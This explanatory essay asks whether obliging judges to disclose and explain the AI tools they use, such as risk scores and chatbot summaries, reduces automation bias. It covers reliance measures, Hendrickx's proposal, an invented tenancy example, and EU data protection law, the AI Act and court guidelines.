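# Whether explaining AI tools makes judges more responsible and less reliant on automated outputs

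## What the claim says and how reliance is measured

Judges in a growing number of courts use software to help them decide cases. One program estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, another calculates the average sentence for an offense, and chatbots such as ChatGPT can summarize a case file or draft part of a judgment. These decision-support tools supply a score, recommendation, summary or draft, and the judge makes the final decision.

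Some legal scholars want judges to understand the AI tools they use and to explain them in their judgments. They argue that a judge who has to do this will feel more responsible for using the tool and see its limits more clearly, and will then stop accepting its outputs unconditionally.

The argument responds to a known weakness called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in aviation and in monitoring jobs have both overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. Similarly, a judge might miss a fact because an automated summary left it out, or detain a defendant because a mistaken risk score put him in the high-risk group. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes it as surprising that European lawmakers wrote the term into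 a regulation, the AI Act, which is the EU's main law on AI.

The most developed research on judges and software concerns the risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss a court date. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of that research, reports that most scores in use come from fairly old statistical methods and a short list of facts, such as age, criminal history and pending charges. The raw result is a probability, such as a 65 percent chance of reoffending. Someone then has to choose the cut-off at which a probability becomes "high risk". That choice cannot be derived from data, because it trades one kind of error for another. Lowering the cut-off misses fewer of those who will reoffend but puts more harmless people in the high-risk group.

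### From understanding a tool to rejecting its errors

The claim has five steps. The judge learns how the tool works, notices its limits, feels responsible for using it, checks its outputs, and rejects the wrong ones. Only the last step improves a decision, and any step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

A judge at a bail hearing may learn that a risk score rests on age, charges and criminal record without considering what that list leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as things a judge can notice but the data do not contain. Or she may know about the gaps and feel no more responsible than before, since someone else chose the tool and put the score in the file. A judge who fears blame for a bad release might also follow the score more closely, because she can point to it afterwards.

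Some AI outputs are harder to check than others. A judge can look up a citation in a draft within minutes, but she cannot check in advance whether the defendant will appear in court in March. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, notes that people have shown automation bias even when they had only one task, and that this may be partly because outputs are difficult to verify. It also describes the research on time pressure as ambiguous, with effects that seem to depend on the task, so a crowded court list does not necessarily make the bias worse. A judge who does check may still reach the wrong conclusion and reject a correct score.

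A training course that leaves judges better informed about an algorithm has therefore achieved the first step. Finding out whether the course also reduces errors requires examining the judges' decisions.

### Three things called "explanation"

The word "explanation" is ambiguous here because it covers messages with different senders and recipients. An AI explanation is information that the tool shows its user about why it produced an output. For a risk score, this might be a list of the facts that raised the score. The judge receives this information and does not have to say anything to anyone.

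Under the scholars' proposal, the judge gives the explanation, and the parties, the public and perhaps an appeal court read it. In a pragmatic explanation, she states whether, when and how she used an AI tool in reaching the decision. In a technical explanation, she describes in the judgment how the tool works in general or how it reached a given output. Both require much more of her than disclosure, which means only telling the parties or the public that she used an AI tool.

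A warning is a notice to the decision-maker about a tool's limits or errors. Like an AI explanation, it is given to the judge, but it doesn't have to be about the case she is deciding. If the same notice accompanies every output, it can alert her that some scores are wrong without helping her identify which ones.

Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. If an experiment finds that people who read an AI explanation keep making the same mistakes, that finding is about reading reasons supplied by a machine. Having to write her own reasons for an appeal court might still make a judge more careful, or might only make her better at writing them. Likewise, evidence that people take more care when they know they must justify a decision does not show whether a judge can correctly explain how a tool works internally, or whether trying to do so adds anything to the ordinary duty of giving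 reasons.

### Trust and reliance

Reliance is behavior, namely whether the judge follows the tool's recommendation or overrides it by deciding differently. Trust is an attitude, which researchers commonly measure by asking people about it. For instance, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) asks people to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree that an AI fact-checking system is competent, that it is honest, and that they would feel comfortable acting on its information.

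Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* against treating low scores on a trust questionnaire as proof that someone has stopped relying on AI. They write that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI answers shallow and weak at mathematics but still relied on them heavily, apparently because a machine was socially easier to approach than a human expert. Similarly, a judge with forty cases on her list could say in a survey that she has grown skeptical of the risk score and still approve whatever it recommends.

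High trust is no better a guide. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may think well of a system because it tends to agree with them, which is little evidence of whether they can spot its errors.

Written records are also incomplete evidence of reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on real conversations with chatbots, notes that the logs show what users typed next but mostly don't show their beliefs or later decisions. A judge's own account of how she used a chatbot calls for the same caution, because it shows what she wrote about her reliance, and she may not know how much an early draft shaped her view of the case.

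### A worked example

Counting how often judges follow a tool doesn't show whether they rely on it too much, since following it is sometimes right. Overreliance means following an incorrect output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance as following correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, and notes that explanations had seldom led people to rely on tools this way.

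In an invented example, a tool gives yes-or-no recommendations in 100 cases and is right in 70 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, a judge who rejects a wrong recommendation reaches the right decision. At first she follows 63 of the 70 right recommendations and 24 of the 30 wrong ones, or 87 in all. She decides 69 cases correctly, 63 by following right recommendations and 6 by rejecting wrong ones. This is one fewer than if she had followed the tool every time.

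Now she receives an explanation, and it makes her more distrustful of the tool in general. She follows 49 of the right outputs and 18 of the wrong ones, so acceptance drops from 87 to 67. Her correct decisions also fall, to 61 (49 right outputs followed and 12 wrong ones rejected), because she rejects 6 more wrong outputs but also 14 more right ones. The drop in acceptance would still look like success to anyone worried about automation bias.

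Suppose instead that the explanation helps her tell right outputs from wrong ones. She still follows 63 of the right outputs but only 12 of the wrong ones. The number of outputs she accepts falls by less, to 75, and her correct decisions rise to 81.

| | Right outputs followed (of 70) | Wrong outputs followed (of 30) | Outputs accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 63 | 24 | 87 | 69 |
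| Explanation breeds general distrust | 49 | 18 | 67 | 61 |
| Explanation helps her spot errors | 63 | 12 | 75 | 81 |

Schoeffer and colleagues offer a way to separate how much a person follows a tool from how well she picks the occasions. Imagine a judge who accepts a share *a* of the outputs blindly, with no idea which are right. If the tool is right 70 percent of the time, she can expect this share of correct decisions:

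0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.3 + 0.4*a*

The first term is the number of right outputs she accepts by chance, and the second is the number of wrong ones she rejects by chance. Blindly accepting 87 outputs would give about 65 correct decisions, and blindly accepting 67 would give about 57. The judge in the example made 69 correct decisions before the explanation and 61 after she came to distrust the tool, so she beat blind acceptance by roughly 4 both times. She made fewer correct decisions the second time because she followed a mostly reliable tool less often and got no better at spotting its errors. When the explanation did help, she made 81 correct decisions, compared with the 60 she would have made by blindly accepting 75 outputs.

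Accuracy alone can mislead as well. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who accept half of a tool's outputs and get half of their decisions right. Two interventions each raise their accuracy to 60 percent. Under the first, acceptance falls to 30 percent and people accept only correct outputs. Under the second, acceptance rises to 90 percent and people reject only correct outputs. A court administrator who looked only at the error rate would rate the two equally, although in the second case people accept nearly every output and are wrong whenever they reject one. A study of reliance therefore has to report both acceptance and accuracy, preferably with separate figures for correct and incorrect outputs.

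### What the judge thought first

The example leaves out what the judge would have decided on her own. If she meant to release the defendant anyway, a recommendation to release changed nothing, and calling her decision reliance is a little odd. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, restrict the idea to cases of disagreement. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person's final decision follows the tool when their own first answer differed from the tool's.

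Experimenters measure reliance by having participants decide, see the tool's output, and decide again. Some then compute the "switch fraction", the share of cases in which people drop their first answer for the tool's, or the "weight of advice", how far they move toward the tool's answer on a continuous scale. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that these figures describe reliance but don't show whether it was appropriate.

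*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a sharper pair of measures, limited to cases where either the person or the tool was right and the other was wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched when they had been wrong and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they had been right and the tool was wrong. Cases where people gave up a correct first judgment for a wrong output are also a direct measure of automation bias, and *Stuck on Suggestions* calls these "negative consultations".

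Whether a decision counts as overreliance can depend on the measure. Suppose a judge already intends to detain a defendant, the tool wrongly recommends detention, and she detains him. This is overreliance under the plain definition, because she followed a wrong output, but not under the two-stage scheme, because the tool did not change her mind. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the plain definition, ten that used the two-stage scheme, and two that used another scheme. Overreliance rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

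Guo and colleagues object more fundamentally that the usual definition confuses misjudging a tool's overall accuracy with failing to see when to follow it. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and weighs it perfectly, but can still be wrong in a given case. They split the gap between the two into the loss from following the tool too much or too little overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Someone who misjudges the tool's accuracy may need the accuracy figures, which a warning could include, but someone who knows the figures and still chooses badly may need a reason to think harder about the individual case, or better information about it.

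Schoeffer and colleagues note that the two-stage method differs from many real decisions, in which people give no independent answer before the AI output arrives, and that people who have given a first answer may stick to it. A judge who opens a file that already contains the score, for example, never records what she would have thought without it. Another problem is that the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Thirteen of those studies measured overreliance, but only 8 measured underreliance, which was the distrustful judge's error in the example.

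### What counts as right in a court

Measuring appropriate reliance requires knowing which outputs were right. For risk scores this is partly possible, because researchers can check whether a released defendant reoffends or misses a court date. But nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss as the selective label problem. Estimating this from released defendants whose records look the same is risky, because the judge may have detained the others for a reason that the records do not contain.

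The outcome is also hard to measure. Records count arrests and convictions, but many crimes go unreported, and the number of arrests depends partly on how many police officers are looking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more confidence in studies that use missed court dates, which depend less on police resources.

A single probability is hard to call right or wrong. If a tool gives a man a 10 percent chance of reoffending and he reoffends, the estimate may still have been good. The test is whether about 10 in 100 people with that score reoffend. His case counts as an error only once somebody has set a cut-off and turned the number into "low risk". An override also doesn't prove that the judge disbelieved the score. At sentencing, she may accept that a man is unlikely to reoffend and still send him to prison, as punishment or to deter others. It would be a mistake to count this as underreliance,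 because her decision reflects her view of the sentence's purpose rather than doubt about the risk.

The legal correctness of an opinion and the right size of a damages award are even harder to measure, which is partly why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose risk assessment as their main case. Two competent courts can read the same statute differently, and a reversal on appeal settles which reading prevails without proving that the lower court reasoned badly. Raees and Papangelis see a similar gap in research on generative AI, the kind that writes text. Its outputs often have no fixed correct answer, while existing measures mostly assume advice that one either accepts or rejects. A judge may keep two paragraphs of a chatbot's draft, rewrite the third and drop the rest. A researcher can check whether the precedents in the draft exist and whether the quotations are accurate, but nobody can sort such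 drafts into 70 right ones and 30 wrong ones, so the calculation from the 100 cases can't be applied.

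## A proposal that judges explain the AI tools they use

Victoria Hendrickx, a doctoral researcher in law at KU Leuven in Belgium, makes the claim most fully in *Rethinking the judicial duty to state reasons in the age of automation?* (2024). She starts from European judges' existing duty to give reasons for their judgments. Under her proposal, judges who rely on AI would also have to explain what they used it for and how it works.

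### The duty judges already have

The European Court of Human Rights derives a duty to give reasons from the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, although the Convention does not mention the duty. The EU's Court of Justice derives a similar duty from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Some countries write the duty into their law. Belgium's constitution, for example, requires reasons for every judgment. Common-law countries have no general duty of this kind.

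The Strasbourg court enforces a formal duty to state reasons, which means that a judgment must contain reasons but they don't have to be correct. In a companion article, *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation?* (2024), Hendrickx traces the limits of this duty through the case law. Under *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), judges must answer arguments that could change the outcome, but not every argument. A court breaches the duty if it ignores evidence that is crucial to a conviction or acquittal, as in *Grădinar v. Moldova* (2008), or if its reasons contradict each other, as in *Hirvisaari v. Finland* (2001). A judge may sometimes simply adopt the lower court's reasons. A substantive duty demands a fuller justification. Hendrickx's examples are Brazil's code of civil procedure and Mexico's code of criminal procedure.

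The formal duty does little to limit judges' use of AI. If a judge pastes in a chatbot's coherent answer to the defendant's main argument, the judgment may well comply. The duty doesn't require the judge to say where the text came from. Hendrickx concludes that the EU's data protection law and its AI Act only partly fill this gap.

She says the duty has three goals and argues that AI can undermine each. Legitimacy means that the public sees the courts as worthy of their role. Judges are often unelected, so they need to show that they decide by law rather than personal preference, which is harder if they rely on a tool that uses unrepresentative data or reflects its developer's values. Transparency means that the parties can see how the judge reached the result and decide whether to appeal. A judge who doesn't understand an output can't show them this. Accountability means that others can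 scrutinize how judges use their power. She draws on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that publicity guards against the abuse of that power, and concludes that giving reasons "maximises responsibility".

### What judges would have to explain

Hendrickx's pragmatic explanation is a list of eleven items based on existing court guidelines, especially UNESCO's. Judges would say whether they used an AI tool, which version, and whether it is proprietary or open-source. They would state its known limits, the stage at which they used it, and why they chose it. They would also explain how far they used its output in their reasoning, whether it changed their initial view of the case, and how they checked it. If they used generative AI, they would mark the passages it wrote and disclose their prompts. They would also say whether they had received training. Hendrickx takes the stages from an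 existing division of a judge's work into reading the case and finding the applicable law, establishing the facts, assessing the dispute, deciding it, and writing the judgment.

The technical explanation can be global or case-specific. A global explanation covers the tool's purpose, training data, structure and accuracy. For a risk score, it could list the facts the tool uses and how much each one counts. A case-specific explanation might be that a defendant's score was high mainly because of his age and two missed court dates. Hendrickx would always require the global explanation and add the case-specific one where necessary. She also wants judges to describe the main design choices and the organization around the tool.

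Judges could use software that generates AI explanations to help them write the technical part. The case-specific explanation a judge gives the parties might then be little more than the tool's own explanation.

### An invented disclosure

Suppose a tenant sues her landlord over water damage, and the case depends on whether she reported the leak in time. A disclosure that covers the whole list might read:

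> I used LexDraft 3.1, a proprietary chatbot, in this case to save time. Chatbots can leave facts out of summaries, invent precedents and reproduce biases from their training texts. While establishing the facts, I had it summarize 340 pages of correspondence, and I used the summary as background. While writing the judgment, I had it draft paragraphs 14 and 15, which I adopted word for word, in quotation marks. My prompts are in the annex. My first view was that the tenant had reported the leak too late, and the summary did not change it. I then read the correspondence and found her email of March 3, which the summary had left out. I now find that she reported the leak in time. I also looked up both precedents in paragraph 15. I have taken the court's one-day course on AI. The chatbot writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, using patterns from a large body of text. Its maker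 has not published what that text contains. I cannot say why the summary left out the email.

This judge checked the summary and corrected a mistake that would have decided the case. But a judge who never opened the correspondence could submit almost the same text, replacing the sentences about the email with "I reviewed the summary and found it satisfactory", and the tenant would lose.

| What the judge states | What an answer requires | Would the same words do for the next case? |
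|---|---|---|
| Use of a tool, its version and type | Reading the product name | Yes |
| Known limits | Reading a standard list once | Yes |
| Stage of use | Remembering it | Often |
| Reason for choosing the tool | Almost nothing | Yes |
| How far the output entered the reasoning | Comparing the output with the judgment | No |
| Effect on the first view | Having formed a view beforehand | Yes, if the answer is "none" |
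| Checks | Checking, or merely claiming to have checked | Yes, if the judge gives no details |
| Passages written by AI | Comparing the draft with the judgment | No |
| Prompts | Copying them | No, but copying takes no thought |
| Training | Almost nothing | Yes |
| How the tool works in general | Learning it, or copying a standard paragraph | Yes |
| Why it produced this output | Obtaining an AI explanation and assessing it | No |

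Two of the items make a judge compare the tool's output with the judgment, which shows where the words came from but not whether they are true. Only the item on checks directly addresses wrong outputs, and it requires judges only to say whether they checked. Few judges would want an appeal court to read "I did not check the summary", but that would be a complete answer.

A stricter rule could require judges to name the documents they read and the errors they found. False statements would then be riskier, because the parties know the file too. If the court also published the summary, the tenant would notice that her email was missing. She could appeal on that basis even if the disclosure had not made the judge more careful.

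The item on the judge's first view has a different weakness, because a judge who used the chatbot before reading the case file may have no first view to report. Hendrickx herself doubts whether judges can say how they would have decided without the tool.

Disclosure could become even more routine. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), an article on administrative decisions, describes how predictive AI could recommend results to overworked officials and generative AI could supply the reasons, so that the officials would only have to approve them. A chatbot could fill in most of the invented disclosure just as easily.

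### From explaining a tool to feeling responsible for it

Hendrickx expects that giving technical explanations would teach judges about their tools, making them feel more responsible and question outputs more. She also expects pragmatic explanations to reduce automation bias by making judges reason more reflectively.

Requiring judges to explain an AI tool might not teach them about it if somebody else writes the explanation. A court's technical staff could draft one accurate paragraph about a risk score, and every judge could paste it into every judgment. The parties would still learn something about the tool.

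Her claim that explaining AI tools makes judges more responsible combines two ideas, being answerable and feeling responsible. The argument she takes from Bentham is about the first. If judges publish their reasons, other people can criticize them and hold them to account. But a judge can be answerable for using a tool without feeling any different about it. If judges are careful because they expect criticism, having readers who might catch their mistakes matters more than being able to describe the software.

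She also writes that judges "must" engage more critically with the tool. A judge who took the duty seriously would have to, but the studies she cites offer little evidence on whether judges with a full court list would actually do so.

She cites no study of how technical explanations affect judges. The research she mentions at that point is about the public, and suggests that explanations improve people's understanding of AI outcomes and increase their trust and acceptance. She cites Klingbeil (2024), Kolkman and colleagues (2024) and Miller (2023) for the claim that pragmatic explanations reduce automation bias.

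In Klingbeil's experiment, people followed advice they knew came from an AI even when it contradicted their own assessment. This supports her account of the problem but doesn't test her remedy. Kolkman and colleagues studied an AI tool for Dutch courts, and she cites them elsewhere for the finding that algorithms cannot give legally meaningful explanations of their outputs. If that is right, it counts against requiring judges to explain individual outputs.

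Hendrickx's reference to "Miller 2023" is harder to identify. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), a position paper by the computer scientist Tim Miller, argues that giving people recommendations with explanations does little to correct either overreliance or underreliance. In a study he describes, many expert board-game players did not really engage with an AI assistant's advice, and adding explanations didn't help because they mostly ignored those too. But Hendrickx also cites "Miller 2023" for an experiment in which people trusted an AI-written summary rather than work through the explanations. That experiment does not appear in Tim Miller's paper, so she may have meant another text, perhaps *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. She uses the reference first to support the claim that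 the duty she proposes would reduce overreliance, and later to question whether explanations do so.

Tim Miller's paper gives some support to a related idea. He reports experiments with "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept a recommendation, for example by having them decide first. This slightly reduced overreliance, but it did not improve overall performance by a statistically significant amount, and participants liked it least. If the same holds for judges, it would make more sense to have them write down a first view before opening the tool than to ask about it afterwards. Miller cautions that the studies in which people didn't engage with explanations used members of the public and low stakes, so experts making serious decisions might behave differently.

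He also recommends that decision-makers record the evidence for and against their decision, including evidence the tool did not have, and why they rejected the alternatives. Judges already do much of this when they write a good judgment. He lists this recommendation as part of a research agenda and does not test whether such records prevent mistakes.

Some research on explanations is more positive. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and find that explanations reduce overreliance in some situations. This suggests a better version of Hendrickx's argument. A duty to explain might make judges check more because an unchecked error would be more embarrassing, even if they learned nothing about how the tool works. But the participants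 in that study read a machine's explanations rather than writing their own.

### Her own objections

Hendrickx says the question mark in her title is intentional, and she ends without deciding whether courts should adopt the heavier duty. She raises most of the objections herself.

She thinks the biggest difficulty may be that judges lack technical training and will probably never know enough to explain a complex model fully. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) separates two causes of this difficulty. Some systems are opaque to people without technical knowledge, and a course could help with that. Others are hard even for experts to follow, because machine learning works differently from human reasoning. Letting specialists write the technical explanation would make the duty to explain feasible, but it would also remove the main reason to expect judges to learn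 from it.

Another problem is that the methods for explaining complex models only approximate how those models work, and their results can be inconsistent. A judge might therefore give the parties a clear but false account of why a defendant received a high score. This is much less of a problem for simple tools. If a risk score just adds up points for age and past offenses, the judge can print the calculation. A court could use only tools this simple for high-stakes decisions, as some computer scientists recommend, but this would exclude chatbots.

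More information can also make a judgment harder to understand. Hendrickx asks whether an 80-page judgment is better than a 20-page one, and points to research in which people with too much information missed crucial details or stopped reading. Courts could reduce the problem by putting prompts and version numbers in an annex, so that in the judgment itself the judge explains only what the tool contributed and what the judge checked.

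The extra work is a serious drawback, since courts adopt these tools largely to save time, and much of that saving could disappear if judges have to examine every output thoroughly. In the tenancy case, though, saving time by not reading the correspondence meant risking missing the email. If a tool saves time only when nobody checks it, the court should weigh the resulting errors against the time saved. For minor uses, such as correcting grammar, a short statement would be enough.

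The duty could also produce more appeals. She reports that in Brazil and Mexico, where the duty is substantive, parties often appeal simply because they disagree with the reasoning. But an appeal over an invented precedent or a missing email is worth an appeal court's time. Lawmakers could discourage less worthwhile appeals by allowing appeals over a faulty disclosure only if the fault might have affected the outcome. The Strasbourg court already applies a similar test when it requires judges to answer only arguments that could change the result.

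Finally, the duty might shift responsibility from the companies that build the tools to the judges who use them. A judge might have to defend a company's choice of training data without having seen the data. It would be fairer to make companies answer for a tool's design and accuracy, and judges for their decision to rely on it. Courts could include this division of responsibility in their contracts by requiring companies to supply the technical information.

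These replies make the proposal more workable but narrower. Specialists and vendors would explain the tool, and judges would explain only how they used it. That would leave little of the idea that judges become more careful by learning how the software works.

### Keeping records instead

Hendrickx also considers an alternative from Cobbe and colleagues, who want institutions to make automated decisions "reviewable". This means keeping records that let others examine the whole process, from the purchase of a tool to the effects of its use. In their view, explanations of a model often miss the source of a problem, such as using the tool for an unsuitable purpose.

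The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts review decisions by public officials. The courts usually ask whether the official followed a proper process, not whether the outcome was right. For instance, the official must consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can apply this test to software without understanding its inner workings. The reviewer only needs to know which factors the designers chose, what data they trained the model on, what someone entered in the case, and which outputs the official relied on.

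The records would cover four stages. When commissioning a tool, managers would document why they wanted it, what risks they expected and what they agreed with the supplier. Developers would record how they collected the data and how they trained and tested the model. The records would also cover the tool's use and its consequences, and any later audits. Each group would answer for its own part, which meets the objection about shifting responsibility to judges. Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything, because too much information can hide what matters and create risks of surveillance. A detailed log of judges' work could also raise concerns about judicial independence.

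In the tenancy case, the court's software could automatically save the chatbot's version, the prompts, the summary and the draft, so the judge would not have to describe them. The tenant's lawyer could then compare the summary with the file. Over many cases, the court could count how often judges adopted the tool's drafts unchanged and how often those drafts contained invented precedents. Counting these from individual disclosures would be much harder, especially if judges worded them differently.

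A log would not show whether the judge read the correspondence attentively or, if it was on paper, whether the judge read it at all. Cobbe and colleagues offer a framework but do not test whether keeping records makes decision-makers more careful. Judges who expect somebody to read the log might check more, but if nobody reads it, they have little reason to change how they work.

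## European law and court guidelines on explaining and disclosing AI

European law already contains parts of the duty that Hendrickx proposes. The EU's data protection law entitles some people to learn how a machine reached a decision about them, and from December 2027 the AI Act will require courts to tell people when certain AI systems help decide their cases. Judges also have guidelines from international bodies and their own judicial councils. The rules differ in who must explain, to whom, and what the explanation must contain, and few of them tell the judge to check the output.

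The tenancy case can serve as a test if the judge now sits in an EU country and never notices that the chatbot's summary left out the tenant's email about the leak.

### Data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers automated decisions. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that people have a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies. Under Article 15, a person facing such a decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

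The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the meaning of that phrase on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. It must describe the procedure and principles behind the result, so that the customer can tell which personal data went into it, but it need not include the algorithm. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

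Companies cannot refuse to explain their method simply by calling it a secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if a company believes the information includes a trade secret, it must inform an authority or a court, which then balances both sides' interests.

The ruling covers only fully automated decisions, so it rarely helps a litigant. If a judge considers a tool's output along with the rest of the case and can depart from it, the decision does not rest solely on automated processing, and Article 22 usually does not apply. A token signature would not be enough, but the judge in the tenancy case heard the parties, weighed their arguments and relied on a bad summary for just one fact. Under the GDPR, she counts as a human decision-maker whether or not she opened the correspondence.

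A defendant might try to get around this with the 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, in which the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when granting or refusing a contract. The defendant could argue by analogy that a risk score is the real decision if the judge nearly always follows it. The analogy is uncertain because *SCHUFA* was about contracts and a separate EU directive governs most personal data in criminal cases. The defendant would also have to show that the judge relied on the score, and a judgment that matches the score does not prove that.

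### The AI Act's rules for courts

The AI Act applies even when a judge makes the final decision. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, many of which Annex III lists by area. Point 8(a) covers AI intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts.

A tool that a company sells to courts for summarizing evidence fits this description well, although the company might argue that the tool does only preparatory work and poses no significant risk. A general chatbot is harder to classify because classification under the Act depends on the purpose the maker intended, which may have been writing emails and essays. Under Article 25, a court that puts such a chatbot to a high-risk use can take on the maker's legal duties.

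In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. When someone turns a product into a high-risk system, the amended Article 25 requires the original maker to hand over technical documentation and information about known failures, unless the maker has clearly specified that nobody should use the product that way. A chatbot company could put that in its terms of use. A court that turned the chatbot into a high-risk system would then be responsible for it but have no right under this article to that information.

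Article 14(4)(b) is the provision that names automation bias. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on it. These people must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. A maker might meet these requirements with a manual, an on-screen warning and AI explanations alongside the output, all of which would go to the judge and not to the tenant. Article 14 requires that the judge be able to check the output, but not that the judge actually do so. The maker could therefore comply in full even if the judge accepted every summary without reading it.

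Article 14(5) of the AI Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The Act has no such rule for AI-generated summaries of evidence.

Article 26 sets duties for the "deployer", the person or organization using the system, which here would probably be the court. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. This notice is disclosure in the narrow sense, because it does not have to include what the system contributed. The logs resemble the records that Cobbe and colleagues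 recommend, but Article 26 does not give the parties a right to see the logs.

Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, goes further and gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms in society, notes that the right applies only where the GDPR does not already provide one. It is therefore mainly relevant to cases in which a judge was really involved.

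Article 86 is the EU rule closest to Hendrickx's pragmatic explanation. A reasoned judgment already contains the main elements of the decision, so the tenant would mainly gain an account of what the chatbot did. But she has to ask for it, and a court official could write the answer. The article also does not expressly require the court to say whether the judge checked the summary.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Whether an ordinary tenancy judgment counts as such a text is debatable, but this will seldom matter because the duty has an exception. It does not apply if a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A judge who reads the draft and issues it as her own judgment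 would normally meet both conditions.

The exception gives publishers a reason to review what they publish, because they don't have to label text they have reviewed. The incentive is weak for judges, who have to read and sign their judgments anyway. Even a judge who reads paragraph 14 carefully may not notice that an email is missing. Under Hendrickx's proposal, a judge who reviewed a draft would still have to disclose the draft and describe the review.

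### What the 2026 amendments changed

Article 4, on AI literacy, concerns the first step in the scholars' argument, that judges learn how their tools work. It originally required makers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to "support the development" of literacy and specified that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. According to the preamble, the stricter duty burdened companies, particularly smaller ones. The weaker duty also applies to courts, so a court can now comply by offering its judges a suitable course, even if some of them finish it without understanding the tool.

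The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for systems in Annex III, including those for courts, by sixteen months to December 2, 2027. Systems in use before then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but makers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. If courts count as public authorities here, a court that installs a tool in 2027 could use it for more than two years before Articles 14 and 26 apply to it.

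The transparency duties in Article 50 began on August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a grace period until December 2, but only for the makers of existing generative systems, who have to mark their output as artificial.

The Omnibus left Article 86 with the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026, so the right to an explanation formally exists. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. If the tenant asked for an explanation today, the court could reply that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk yet. She could answer that Annex III already lists the systems and that lawmakers chose not to postpone her right.

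| Rule | Who explains | To whom | What | Must anyone check the output? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Whoever is responsible for the automated decision | The person concerned, on request | Procedure, principles and data used | No | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Makers and deployers | Their staff | General AI literacy | No | February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
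| AI Act, Article 14 | Maker | People overseeing the system | Capacities, limits and the risk of automation bias | No, but they must be able to | December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | People subject to the decision | That it uses a high-risk system | No, but it must assign someone to oversee the system | December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployer | The public | That AI generated the text | No, but review can remove the duty to disclose | August 2026 |
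| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | The affected person, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | August 2026, with doubtful effect before December 2027 |

### Guidelines for judges

Court guidelines address judges more directly. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) is a body of the Council of Europe, the human rights organization to which the Strasbourg court belongs. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) call for clear documentation whenever generative AI plays any part in judicial decision-making. They also state that the parties have a right to know which elements of a decision the AI assisted with. The tenant would learn that a chatbot had drafted paragraphs 14 and 15, a detail that the bare notice in Article 26 would not give her.

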